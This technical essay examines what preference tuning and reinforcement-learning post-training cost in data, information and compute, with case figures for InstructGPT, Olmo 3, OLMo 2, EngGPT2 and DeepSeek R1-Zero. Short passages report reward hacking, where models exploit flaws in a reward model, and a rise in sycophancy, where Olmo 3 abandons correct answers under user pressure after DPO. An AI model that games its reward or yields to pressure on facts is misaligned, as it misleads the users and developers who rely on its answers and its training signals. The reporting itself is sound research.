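Zhu and Kang also report that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024. They attribute much of this growth to one company, Mercor, and don't expect it to continue. The figure is unlikely to describe total spending, because Scale AI alone earned about $870 million in 2024, and an 88-fold rise would mean that the whole industry had earned little more than $10 million in 2023.

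Zhu and Kang's case studies show why estimates differ so much. The reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 problems. Zhu and Kang assumed that a person would charge $100 to prepare each problem, which makes the data 28 times as expensive as the compute. At $1.30 each, the same number of items would cost $182,000, or about a third as much as the compute. Human data is thus the larger expense when it requires experts, as hard problems with checkable answers often do. For ordinary preference pairs, the evidence suggests that compute is the larger expense, at least when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

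### What the same budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a model can learn enough from cheap, model-generated pairs to make them useful. They spent equal amounts on human and generated data. For $100, they could buy 76 human pairs or about 9,800 generated ones. They tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO. A separate judge model compared the tuned models' answers with reference answers from existing test sets.

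Generated data performed best at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and results then leveled off or got worse. At its best, Olmo 3 7B beat the reference answer on helpfulness 87.6% of the time, but this fell to 79.4% after training on $1,000 of data. The larger set also raised the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence from 5.5% to 17.5%.

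Human data needed a much bigger budget than generated data. Human judgements of helpfulness overtook the best generated data for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, but not for Olmo 3. On summarization, human judgements never caught up, and small amounts even did harm. Qwen 2.5 beat the reference summary 41% of the time before tuning but 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover. The researchers suspect that a small set disrupts the base model's existing ability without providing enough data to improve it.

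The source of the judgements also mattered. One of the human datasets came from Reddit, where a comment counted as preferred if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Tuning on this dataset made all three models worse. Reddit comments can get votes for being funny or visible as well as helpful, and they don't read like a chatbot's answers.

Splitting a $13,000 budget between human and generated data didn't help. For summaries from Llama 3.1 8B, the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for generated data alone.

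These results are strong evidence that generated pairs are the better first purchase for a small model. They are weaker evidence about the highest levels of quality, because a model picked the winners, and models may prefer answers that resemble their own. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other, but that is a small sample. The price of a generated pair also leaves out the cost of training the model that wrote the answers, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, on 940,000 examples. Some of the tuned models' gains probably came secondhand from that training.

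### How much a label can teach

Information theory gives a rough limit on how much a model can learn from one preference judgement. A label showing which of two responses is better carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Labelling errors reduce that amount.

Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that each labeler picks it with probability a, independently of the others. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

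agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives a ≈ 0.84. The information in a label is then

bits per label = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) ≈ 0.36

The same calculation works for other levels of agreement. Banerjee and colleagues provide two, from their own labeling of helpfulness and of summaries:

| Agreement between labelers | Where measured | Each labeler right | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
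| 60% | summaries, 2026 | 72% | 0.15 |
| 63% | Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 73% | InstructGPT, 2022 | 84% | 0.36 |
| 80% | helpfulness, 2026 | 89% | 0.49 |

A label at 80% agreement carries about three times as much information as one at 60%. This is a reason to spend money on clear instructions and good labelers even if that means buying fewer labels.

The estimate of information per label depends on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard. If everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and guessed on the other 54%, labelers would still agree 73% of the time, but the average label would carry 0.46 bits, all from the easy pairs. On the other hand, shared biases make labels less informative about quality than their agreement suggests.

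A ranking of several answers can carry more information than a single comparison. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(362,880) = 18.5 bits. Its 36 pairs would carry 36 bits if they were independent, but they overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also rank above C. This overlap explains why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted on shuffled pairs. Even if all 33,000 rankings had covered nine answers without errors, they would have held about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes.

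### The comparison with pretraining text

A token of text carries much more information by this measure. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates how much in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. If a model has learned only how common each token is, the next token provides about 11 bits of information. Once the model has learned to use the preceding text, this falls to about 3 bits, the figure Ord uses for most of pretraining.

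At 3 bits a token, GPT-3's 300 billion tokens contained about 900 billion bits, roughly 1.5 million times the upper limit for InstructGPT's rankings. That ratio is easy to misread, for several reasons:

- **Much of the surprise is noise.** A phone number on a web page is very surprising, but learning it doesn't help a model to predict other pages. The 3 bits include everything that the model failed to predict, whether or not there was anything to learn.
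- **The label is not all the data.** In half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the larger model's answer always counts as the better one. Anyone who knew which model wrote which answer would learn nothing from the label. The useful information lies in how the two texts differ.
- **A few bits can select a great deal.** Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million. If pretraining has already taught a model to write both polite and rude answers, preference tuning only has to indicate which to use.

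Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4's storage capacity. He assumes the model has about 10^12 parameters, which can store 3 × 10^13 bits, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him. It shows that the model had room for that much information, but not that the model learned that much.

Demonstrations show the limits of counting bits more clearly. At 3 bits a token, a 200-token answer written by a labeler contains 600 bits, about the same as 1,650 preference labels at InstructGPT's level of agreement. Yet Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the model trained on rankings to the one trained only on demonstrations. The bits in the rankings were more useful because they were directly about what people wanted.

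### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

Ord's argument is mainly about reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a model may write thousands of tokens before a program checks whether the result is right. Each attempt, called an episode, yields at most one bit of information, and only if the model succeeds half of the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, the outcome is so predictable that it yields 0.08 bits.

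The first version of DeepSeek R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and the May 2025 update used about 23,000. Ord therefore takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable episode length, which gives 0.0001 bits per token, or 1/30,000 of his figure for pretraining. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a model needs about a million tokens. His pretraining figure is then roughly a million or more times the figure for these tasks.

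John Schulman, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, reached a similar estimate while studying a different question in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, and Schulman wanted to know how small that set could be.

In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it could absorb at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA added 3 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, ample room for that much information, and training only those parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any SFT, could absorb at most 5.3 million bits from its roughly 5.3 million episodes. In SFT with large sets of demonstrations, however, small LoRA versions fell behind, as one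 would expect if they had run out of space.

These experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning transfers little information, but not the claim that it teaches little of value. Two replies from 2026 focus on this difference.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) accepts that if a model writes k answers to a prompt and each one passes or fails, the rewards contain at most k bits. But the rewards separate useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones, because only the useful ones correlate with high rewards. SFT gives the model a complete answer with no indication of which parts matter, so the model has to learn the author's wording along with the method.

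*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce clear gains in as few as ten training steps, which is almost unthinkable in pretraining. It also notes that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, although SFT gets a signal from every token. Since both can train on the same texts, the difference must come from the objective. Next-token prediction provides information about everything in the text, most of which is irrelevant to the task, while the reward provides very little information, all of it about success.

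Ord's position and the essay's are closer than they first appear. Ord writes that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not, and that partial credit could raise the limit. The essay says that a few bits can't teach a language from nothing and that the method works only on a model that already succeeds some of the time. Both predict deep gains in the trained tasks that don't spread far beyond them. Ord considers this a serious loss compared with pretraining, which improved models at thousands of things their developers had not planned. The essay argues that pretraining doesn't generalize far either, and only seems to because its text covers so much.

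For preference tuning, the argument needs to separate the number of reward signals from the amount of information about people's preferences. In RLHF, the reward model scores every answer, so the 256,000 answers that InstructGPT's policy wrote produce 256,000 signals. But the reward model learned what people prefer from their rankings, so scoring more answers adds no new information about those preferences. The essay also assumes that the reward measures exactly what developers want. A reward model trained on a limited number of noisy labels doesn't, and this becomes a problem when training optimizes heavily for its scores.

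### Over-optimizing a reward model

Over-optimization happens when an answer's score keeps rising while its real quality falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this in 2022. Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

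The proxy's score went up throughout, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve with simple formulas in which d is the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty, and so measures how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model:

choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

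Here α measures how much the first bit of optimization helps, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors offset that benefit. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If a better proxy halves β and leaves α unchanged, developers can optimize to twice the value of d before the gold score starts to decline, and the peak is twice as high.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty did not make up for weaker data. It let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but the gold score was no better than with earlier stopping. The penalty can still be a practical way to stop in time. A gold model is more consistent than a group of people, so the exact curves may not hold for human judgements.

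### What more preference data buys

In 2024, Zhenyu Hou and colleagues tested whether RLHF scales as pretraining does. More data, and more varied data, improved their reward models, but the tuned model benefited less. Sampling more answers per prompt helped at first but soon leveled off, larger reward models brought modest gains, and larger tuned models gained less from a reward model of fixed size. They concluded that RLHF uses additional compute less efficiently than pretraining does.

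WorldPM, a 2025 project involving Alibaba's Qwen team, tried a much larger dataset. Its researchers collected 15 million preference pairs from public forums and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters to predict which answer people had preferred. They found three patterns:

| What the tests measured | Effect of more data and larger models |
|---|---|
| Spotting answers that are deliberately misleading | steady improvement |
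| Recognizing correct answers to factual and similar questions | improvement mainly in the larger models |
| Matching the tastes of particular people or AI judges | no consistent trend |

More preference data helps most on tasks with a definite right answer. Taste differs between groups of judges, so more votes from other people aren't enough to establish what a given group wants.

WorldPM also shows that developers don't have to commission all their preference data, because they can collect existing forum votes, as they do pretraining text. The WorldPM researchers trained a reward model first on votes and then on ordinary preference datasets. The training on votes helped with datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. Banerjee and colleagues found that models got worse after training on Reddit votes, but they were tuning chatbots directly on forum comments. Votes seem to be useful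 for teaching a model to judge responses, but a poor way to teach it to write them.

Adding data can also strengthen habits that nobody intended to teach. Olmo 3 7B gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces this growth in sycophancy to the contrast between the two Qwen models, since the one that wrote the chosen answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the other. Only 11 of the preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Sycophancy grew with the amount of data, along a curve much like that of preference learning.

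## How much compute does each stage need?

Training a model on preference pairs takes roughly a ten-thousandth of the FLOP used to pretrain it, and the more elaborate RLHF behind InstructGPT took about a sixtieth. Both methods use more compute per token than pretraining, but far fewer tokens. The ratio of preference-tuning compute to pretraining compute is higher in GPU-hours than in FLOP, because preference tuning keeps chips less busy. It is higher still when the experiments before the final run are included.

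### Cost per token

By the usual rule, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to process or generate a token and 6N in total to train on it, so pretraining and SFT both use 6N FLOP per token. The compute for any other method depends on how many times it runs each token through a model and whether that model is being trained.

In DPO, training a policy with N parameters on both answers in a pair takes 6N FLOP per token, and running the frozen reference model on them takes another 2N, for a total of 8N FLOP per token. Training on two 500-token answers therefore takes as much compute as pretraining the same model on about 1,330 tokens. Another model has usually generated the answers beforehand, which takes 2 FLOP per token for each of that model's parameters.

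In RLHF, the model also writes answers during training. For a model with N parameters, *sGPO* (2026) counts 2N FLOP to generate each token, 2N for the reference model to read it, and 6N to update the policy, or 10N in all. Without a reference model, the total is 8N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this lower figure for a model with 7 billion parameters that writes eight answers of 4,200 tokens to each problem, which comes to 1.88 × 10^15 FLOP per problem. Some recipes without a reference model still use 10N, because the policy rereads each finished answer to recompute its probabilities. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) counts compute this way.

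The reward model and value function need additional compute, because the reward model reads each answer and the value function both reads and learns from it. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives 14N per token for PPO with a full-size value function and 8N for a method without one, both excluding generation. Adding generation and a full-size reward model brings PPO to 18N per token, three times the compute of pretraining.

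| Method | What happens to each token | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and SFT | the model learns from it | 6N |
| DPO | the policy learns from it, the reference reads it | 8N, for both answers |
| Reinforcement learning without a reference | the policy writes it and learns from it | 8N |
| RLHF, before the reward model and value function | the policy writes it and learns from it, the reference reads it | 10N |
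| Reward model with R parameters | the reward model reads it | add 2R |
| Value function with V parameters | the value function learns from it | add 6V |

OpenAI kept the extra compute small for InstructGPT by pairing its 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model and a value function of 6 billion parameters each. Together they added about 0.27N FLOPs per token, where N is the policy's parameter count.

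These formulas are approximate. Researchers often count only the answer tokens, although the models also have to process the prompts. Leaving out the prompts changes the estimate little for a one-line question but a lot for a long document with a short summary.

### Why generation uses chips poorly

By these formulas, generation accounts for a fifth of the FLOP in RLHF with a reference model, but it takes most of the time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65–72% of each training step. Longer answers increase the share. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95%. These measurements come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, but *RLHFSpec*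 (2025) reports that generation also dominates the running time of RLHF.

The main reason is that a model has to generate its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory again. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel.

A 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 64 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model to generate one token takes 19 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at full speed. A chip generating a single answer would therefore spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

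Developers reduce the waste by generating many answers at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. However, the chip also has to store and read intermediate results for the earlier tokens of each answer, and these grow as the answer gets longer. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies repeatedly loading the parameters and these stored results as the main limit on generation speed. It puts a single round of generation at 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

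Answers also differ in length, and a few very long ones can hold up a whole batch. *EfficientRollout* (2026) timed a batch of answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of answers finished | Time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 90% | 16 seconds |
| 99% | 30 seconds |
| 100% | 123 seconds |

For three-quarters of that time, the chips were working on the last 1% of answers. *History Rhymes* reports a step in which the chip that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. If the update has to wait for every answer, the chips that do the training sit idle too.

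One way to speed up generation is speculative decoding, in which a faster method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* reports that this made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast without changing the model's accuracy. Drafting and checking tokens that the model then rejects takes extra arithmetic, so the method can save time and money while using more FLOP.

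Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, affects how much computing a dollar buys. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that an Nvidia A100 chip costs $1.50 an hour and runs at 40% utilization in pretraining. At that price and utilization, a dollar buys about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, and pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. At 8% utilization, the same computation would cost five times as much.

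### InstructGPT

The common claim that preference tuning takes less than 2% of the compute of pretraining comes from OpenAI's figures for the largest InstructGPT model. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for RLHF with pretraining text mixed in, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Together, the two tuning runs used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining.

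The cost formula reproduces the SFT figure fairly well. OpenAI made 16 passes over about 13,000 demonstrations, and the model could handle 2,048 tokens at a time:

6 × 175 billion × 13,000 × 16 × 2,048 = 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 5.2 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI seems to have counted every demonstration as 2,048 tokens long, since most were probably much shorter than that. This run produced the SFT baseline. The model later trained with reinforcement learning made only two passes over the demonstrations, which took about 0.7 petaflop/s-days when calculated the same way.

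OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the 60 petaflop/s-days for RLHF, so the following is an estimate from the published training settings. The policy wrote 256,000 answers, and the run included eight examples of pretraining text for each one. At 2,048 tokens per example, that is 4.2 billion tokens. The prompts and answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens each, so they totaled at most 0.52 billion tokens.

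| Part of the RLHF run | Tokens | FLOP per token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from pretraining text | 4.2 billion | 6N | 51 |
| Reinforcement learning | at most 0.52 billion | 10.3N | at most 11 |

The estimated total of 62 petaflop/s-days is slightly above OpenAI's 60, as expected, because many prompts and answers were shorter than the limit. Training the reward model beforehand added very little. It would have taken about 0.25 petaflop/s-days even if labelers had ranked nine full-length answers to each of the 33,000 prompts.

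About 85% of the compute in the "RLHF" run therefore went to ordinary next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning itself used at most 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. That is closer to the compute needed to make the model more helpful in labelers' eyes, because mixing in pretraining text made little difference to which answers they preferred. But without that text the model lost some of its ability in reading and translation, so the compute needed to tune the model while preserving those abilities is that of the whole run.

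The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other models because it depends on how much pretraining text was in the mix. That amount was a choice, and DPO usually includes none.

### Olmo 3

The most detailed public accounts of training costs since InstructGPT are for Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU-hours and energy at each stage, using records from the chips themselves. Olmo 3 comes in two versions. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Both versions share the base model and a round of SFT on examples of reasoning. These are the final runs for the 32-billion-parameter models:

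| Stage | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 1,423 |
| Mid-training, two runs | 29,058 | 41 |
| Long documents | 23,497 | 27 |
| Shared SFT on reasoning, two runs | 18,070 | 25 |
| **Think only** | **96,561** | **98** |
| DPO | 661 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 68,500 | 86 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 27,400 | 12 |
| **Instruct only** | **7,128** | **5.7** |
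| SFT | 647 | 0.9 |
| DPO | 775 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, generating answers | 2,853 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the model | 2,853 | 0.8 |

For both versions, DPO took less than 0.1% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the DPO run for Instruct cost about $1,550 and pretraining cost $2.1 million. Preference pairs can cost more than a DPO run of this size, even when models write and judge them.

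DPO made up nearly all of Olmo 3's preference tuning, though the reinforcement learning also included some general chat. Most of the remaining post-training was SFT or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For Think, the stages after the shared SFT took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and DPO accounted for less than 1% of the GPU-hours in those stages. Treating all post-training as preference tuning would therefore overstate the compute used for preference tuning more than a hundredfold.

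Post-training Think used 17 times as much energy as post-training Instruct, because Think's answers were longer and it trained for more steps. Its answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and the run trained on 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct. Generating the answers took 71% of Think's own post-training hours and 87% of the energy.

The chips that updated Think spent about 75% of the time waiting for it to generate answers, even after the developers had made several improvements. Their software started a new answer as soon as another finished, which avoided an estimated 54% waste, and ran generation and training at the same time. Generation still took about eight times as long as the corresponding update.

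A stage's share of GPU-hours can differ greatly from its share of FLOP. By the formulas above, Think's reinforcement learning took about 5 or 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half a percent of the FLOP for pretraining, but 9% as many GPU-hours. Each chip generating answers supplied about 76 tokens a second for training. It generated somewhat more than that, because the software discarded some answers before training on them. Ettinger and colleagues report that each chip processed 1,960 tokens a second in pretraining, which takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation.

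DPO used chips inefficiently too. If the 260,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model averaged 1,000 tokens, DPO took 0.006% of the FLOP of pretraining but 0.1% of the GPU-hours. Chips also drew less power during DPO (272–361 watts) than during pretraining (620–649 watts), which supports this estimate. A short run also spends a larger share of its time starting up and saving the model.

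Post-training looks even larger when measured in days. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the 32-billion-parameter base model and nine days turning it into Think, or 16% of the total. They spent much of those nine days on repeated runs, testing and repairs. For the shared SFT, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, then spent another 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. A set of DPO runs with different learning rates took about 18 hours, but an unstable cluster stretched the stage over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems.

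### OLMo 2 and EngGPT2

Estimates for an earlier model, OLMo 2, confirm that DPO needs very little arithmetic. *mSFT* (2026) calculated the FLOP for each stage from the published data and training settings. The last row below corrects the paper's figure for reinforcement learning.

| Stage | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.64 × 10^23 | 1.16 × 10^24 |
| Mid-training | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.04 × 10^23 |
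| SFT | 3.0 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| DPO | 1.9 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning, as published | 8.3 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, corrected | 3.1 × 10^21 | 8.7 × 10^21 |

DPO accounts for about 0.01% of the total compute in both models. This figure leaves out the reference model, which would add only a third to DPO's compute. SFT used about as much compute as DPO.

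The published compute figure for reinforcement learning is too low because it counts only one answer per update. The models generated 10 million answers, and each update trained on a batch of 16 or 32. Counting them all raises post-training's share of total compute from 0.3% to 0.7% for the larger model, and from 0.5% to 1.8% for the smaller one. The smaller model's share is higher partly because its reinforcement learning used PPO with a value function, which the larger model's method lacked.

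An Italian model provides a check on the difference between FLOP and GPU-hours. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe a model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for any one token. They trained it on A100 chips and estimated the cost by assuming an average price of €2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% |
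| Long documents | 2,000 | 14% |
| Mid-training | 12,000 | 8% |
| Post-training | 4,000 | below 10% |

The 4,000 hours cover all post-training, including SFT and preference tuning, and would cost about €8,000 at that price. Post-training used 1.6% of the GPU-hours but only 0.6% of the FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute the low utilization to small batches, frequent pauses to synchronize the chips, testing, and text generation. The gap between hours and FLOP is smaller than for Olmo 3, partly because EngGPT2's pretraining was also inefficient. Olmo 3 reached 41% utilization in pretraining its larger model.

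Preference tuning is a small part of the final training compute in all of these models. Post-training's total share varies much more, depending mainly on how much reinforcement learning is used and how long the answers are. The largest developers have expanded reinforcement learning far beyond the scale of these open models.

### Experiments and generated data

A final training run uses settings that developers chose after many earlier runs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3, but they gave no figure for the experiments. Morrison and colleagues did measure them for Olmo 3, counting failed runs, searches for good settings and comparisons of datasets. The totals below, in GPU-hours, include both sizes and both versions of the model:

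| Stage | Final runs | Experiments | Share spent on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% |

The developers spent about 34 GPU-hours on experiments for each GPU-hour of final DPO training, compared with just over two for each GPU-hour of final pretraining. Including experiments therefore raises DPO's compute from 0.15% to 1.7% of pretraining's, and raises post-training as a whole from 9% to 21% of all GPU-hours.

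The difference arises because a DPO run takes little enough compute to repeat many times, unlike a full pretraining run. Ettinger and colleagues add that post-training, especially reinforcement learning, has less theory to guide it, so they have to find good settings by trial and error. They developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the larger model.

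The experiments were used to discover the recipe, so another developer could copy the published settings and skip many of them. The final-run figures are therefore the better guide for someone tuning an existing model with a known recipe, but they are about five times too low as an estimate of the compute used to create Olmo 3.

The Olmo 3 team also used 4.9 million GPU-hours on another supercomputer to generate examples for SFT and answers for DPO, and to identify problems too easy to be useful in reinforcement learning. These hours aren't comparable with the others, because the machine used AMD MI250X chips and the team counted each chip's two processors separately. Each processor drew about 200 watts, a third of what an H100 draws for similar work. Even so, generating the data caused slightly more carbon emissions than all the final training runs together (675 tonnes compared with 647).

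Morrison and colleagues do not divide those hours among the three uses, so nobody outside the project can tell how many went to preference tuning. This is the largest gap in the accounts. DPO appears to need little compute partly because other models do much of the computation before it begins, and a large part of that computation isn't counted under DPO.

Experiments have taken a larger share of compute as training has gained more stages. Earlier work by Morrison, Strubell and others, mostly on pretraining and with models of up to 13 billion parameters, found that experiments used about half of the compute. A Swiss project suggests that the Olmo 3 figure is not unusual. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the main runs continuing the pretraining of its two models used about 2 million GPU-hours, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. The other 7 million also cover post-training and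 some unrecorded production runs, so experiments used at most that much.

Commercial developers seem to follow the same pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI how much companies spent on the final runs of their released models. They used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and stock-market filings from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai:

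| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Olmo 3's share of 17.8% of GPU-hours falls within this range. The comparison is inexact because the companies' totals also include basic research, generated data and models they never released. The estimates for the Chinese companies also depend heavily on assumptions about prices and utilization. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, and the lower range would make the same FLOP cost considerably more.

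These figures measure spending, and experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The figures support the conclusion that most research compute goes to work other than final runs. However, they combine pretraining and post-training, so they don't show how much any of the three companies spends on preference tuning.

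## Has reinforcement learning on checkable answers closed the cost gap?

The compute gap between pretraining and post-training as a whole has narrowed greatly, and at least one developer has closed it. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training the model used more compute than pretraining its base model. Most of the extra post-training compute that developers describe went into reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as mathematics and code, and preference tuning accounts for little of the growth.

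### Why it can absorb so much compute

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows the difference from preference tuning most clearly, because DeepSeek made it from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings, which the table compares with those of InstructGPT:

| | InstructGPT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | reward model trained on human rankings | fixed rules |
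| Longest answer allowed | about 1,000 tokens | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Training steps | about 500 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 512 | 512 |
| Answers in total | 256,000 | 5.3 million |

The rules rewarded R1-Zero for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit flaws in the reward models during large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model takes additional compute.

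Checking an answer against a known solution stays equally accurate however much the model changes during training. RLHF, by contrast, has to keep the model close to its starting point or stop early to avoid over-optimizing the reward model. R1-Zero's training also used a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to the base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds that mathematics can benefit from a weak KL penalty or none at all.

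Longer answers use more compute per attempt, but they also improve the results. R1-Zero's average score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as its answers grew longer. Both the score and the answer length jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

Developers can also reuse the problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often they repeated each mathematics problem. Repeating a smaller set as many as 25 times did no clear harm, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

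Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies to fewer kinds of tasks than preference tuning. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek added other kinds of training to make R1.

### What developers have disclosed

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI puts pretraining's earlier share at 90–99% of the total, which leaves 1–10% for post-training. InstructGPT's 1.8% for tuning falls within that range.

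DeepSeek started with an even lower share of compute in post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. Post-training therefore used about 0.2% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The 5,000 hours are too few to include training the R1-series models whose reasoning DeepSeek used as examples.

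DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts this at 3.75% of pretraining compute, which matches the ratio of GPU-hours. The share of FLOP must have been smaller, because GPUs perform fewer operations per hour when generating answers than in pretraining. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the usual formulas put its reinforcement learning at about 0.6% of the pretraining FLOP. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the share would be 2.4%.

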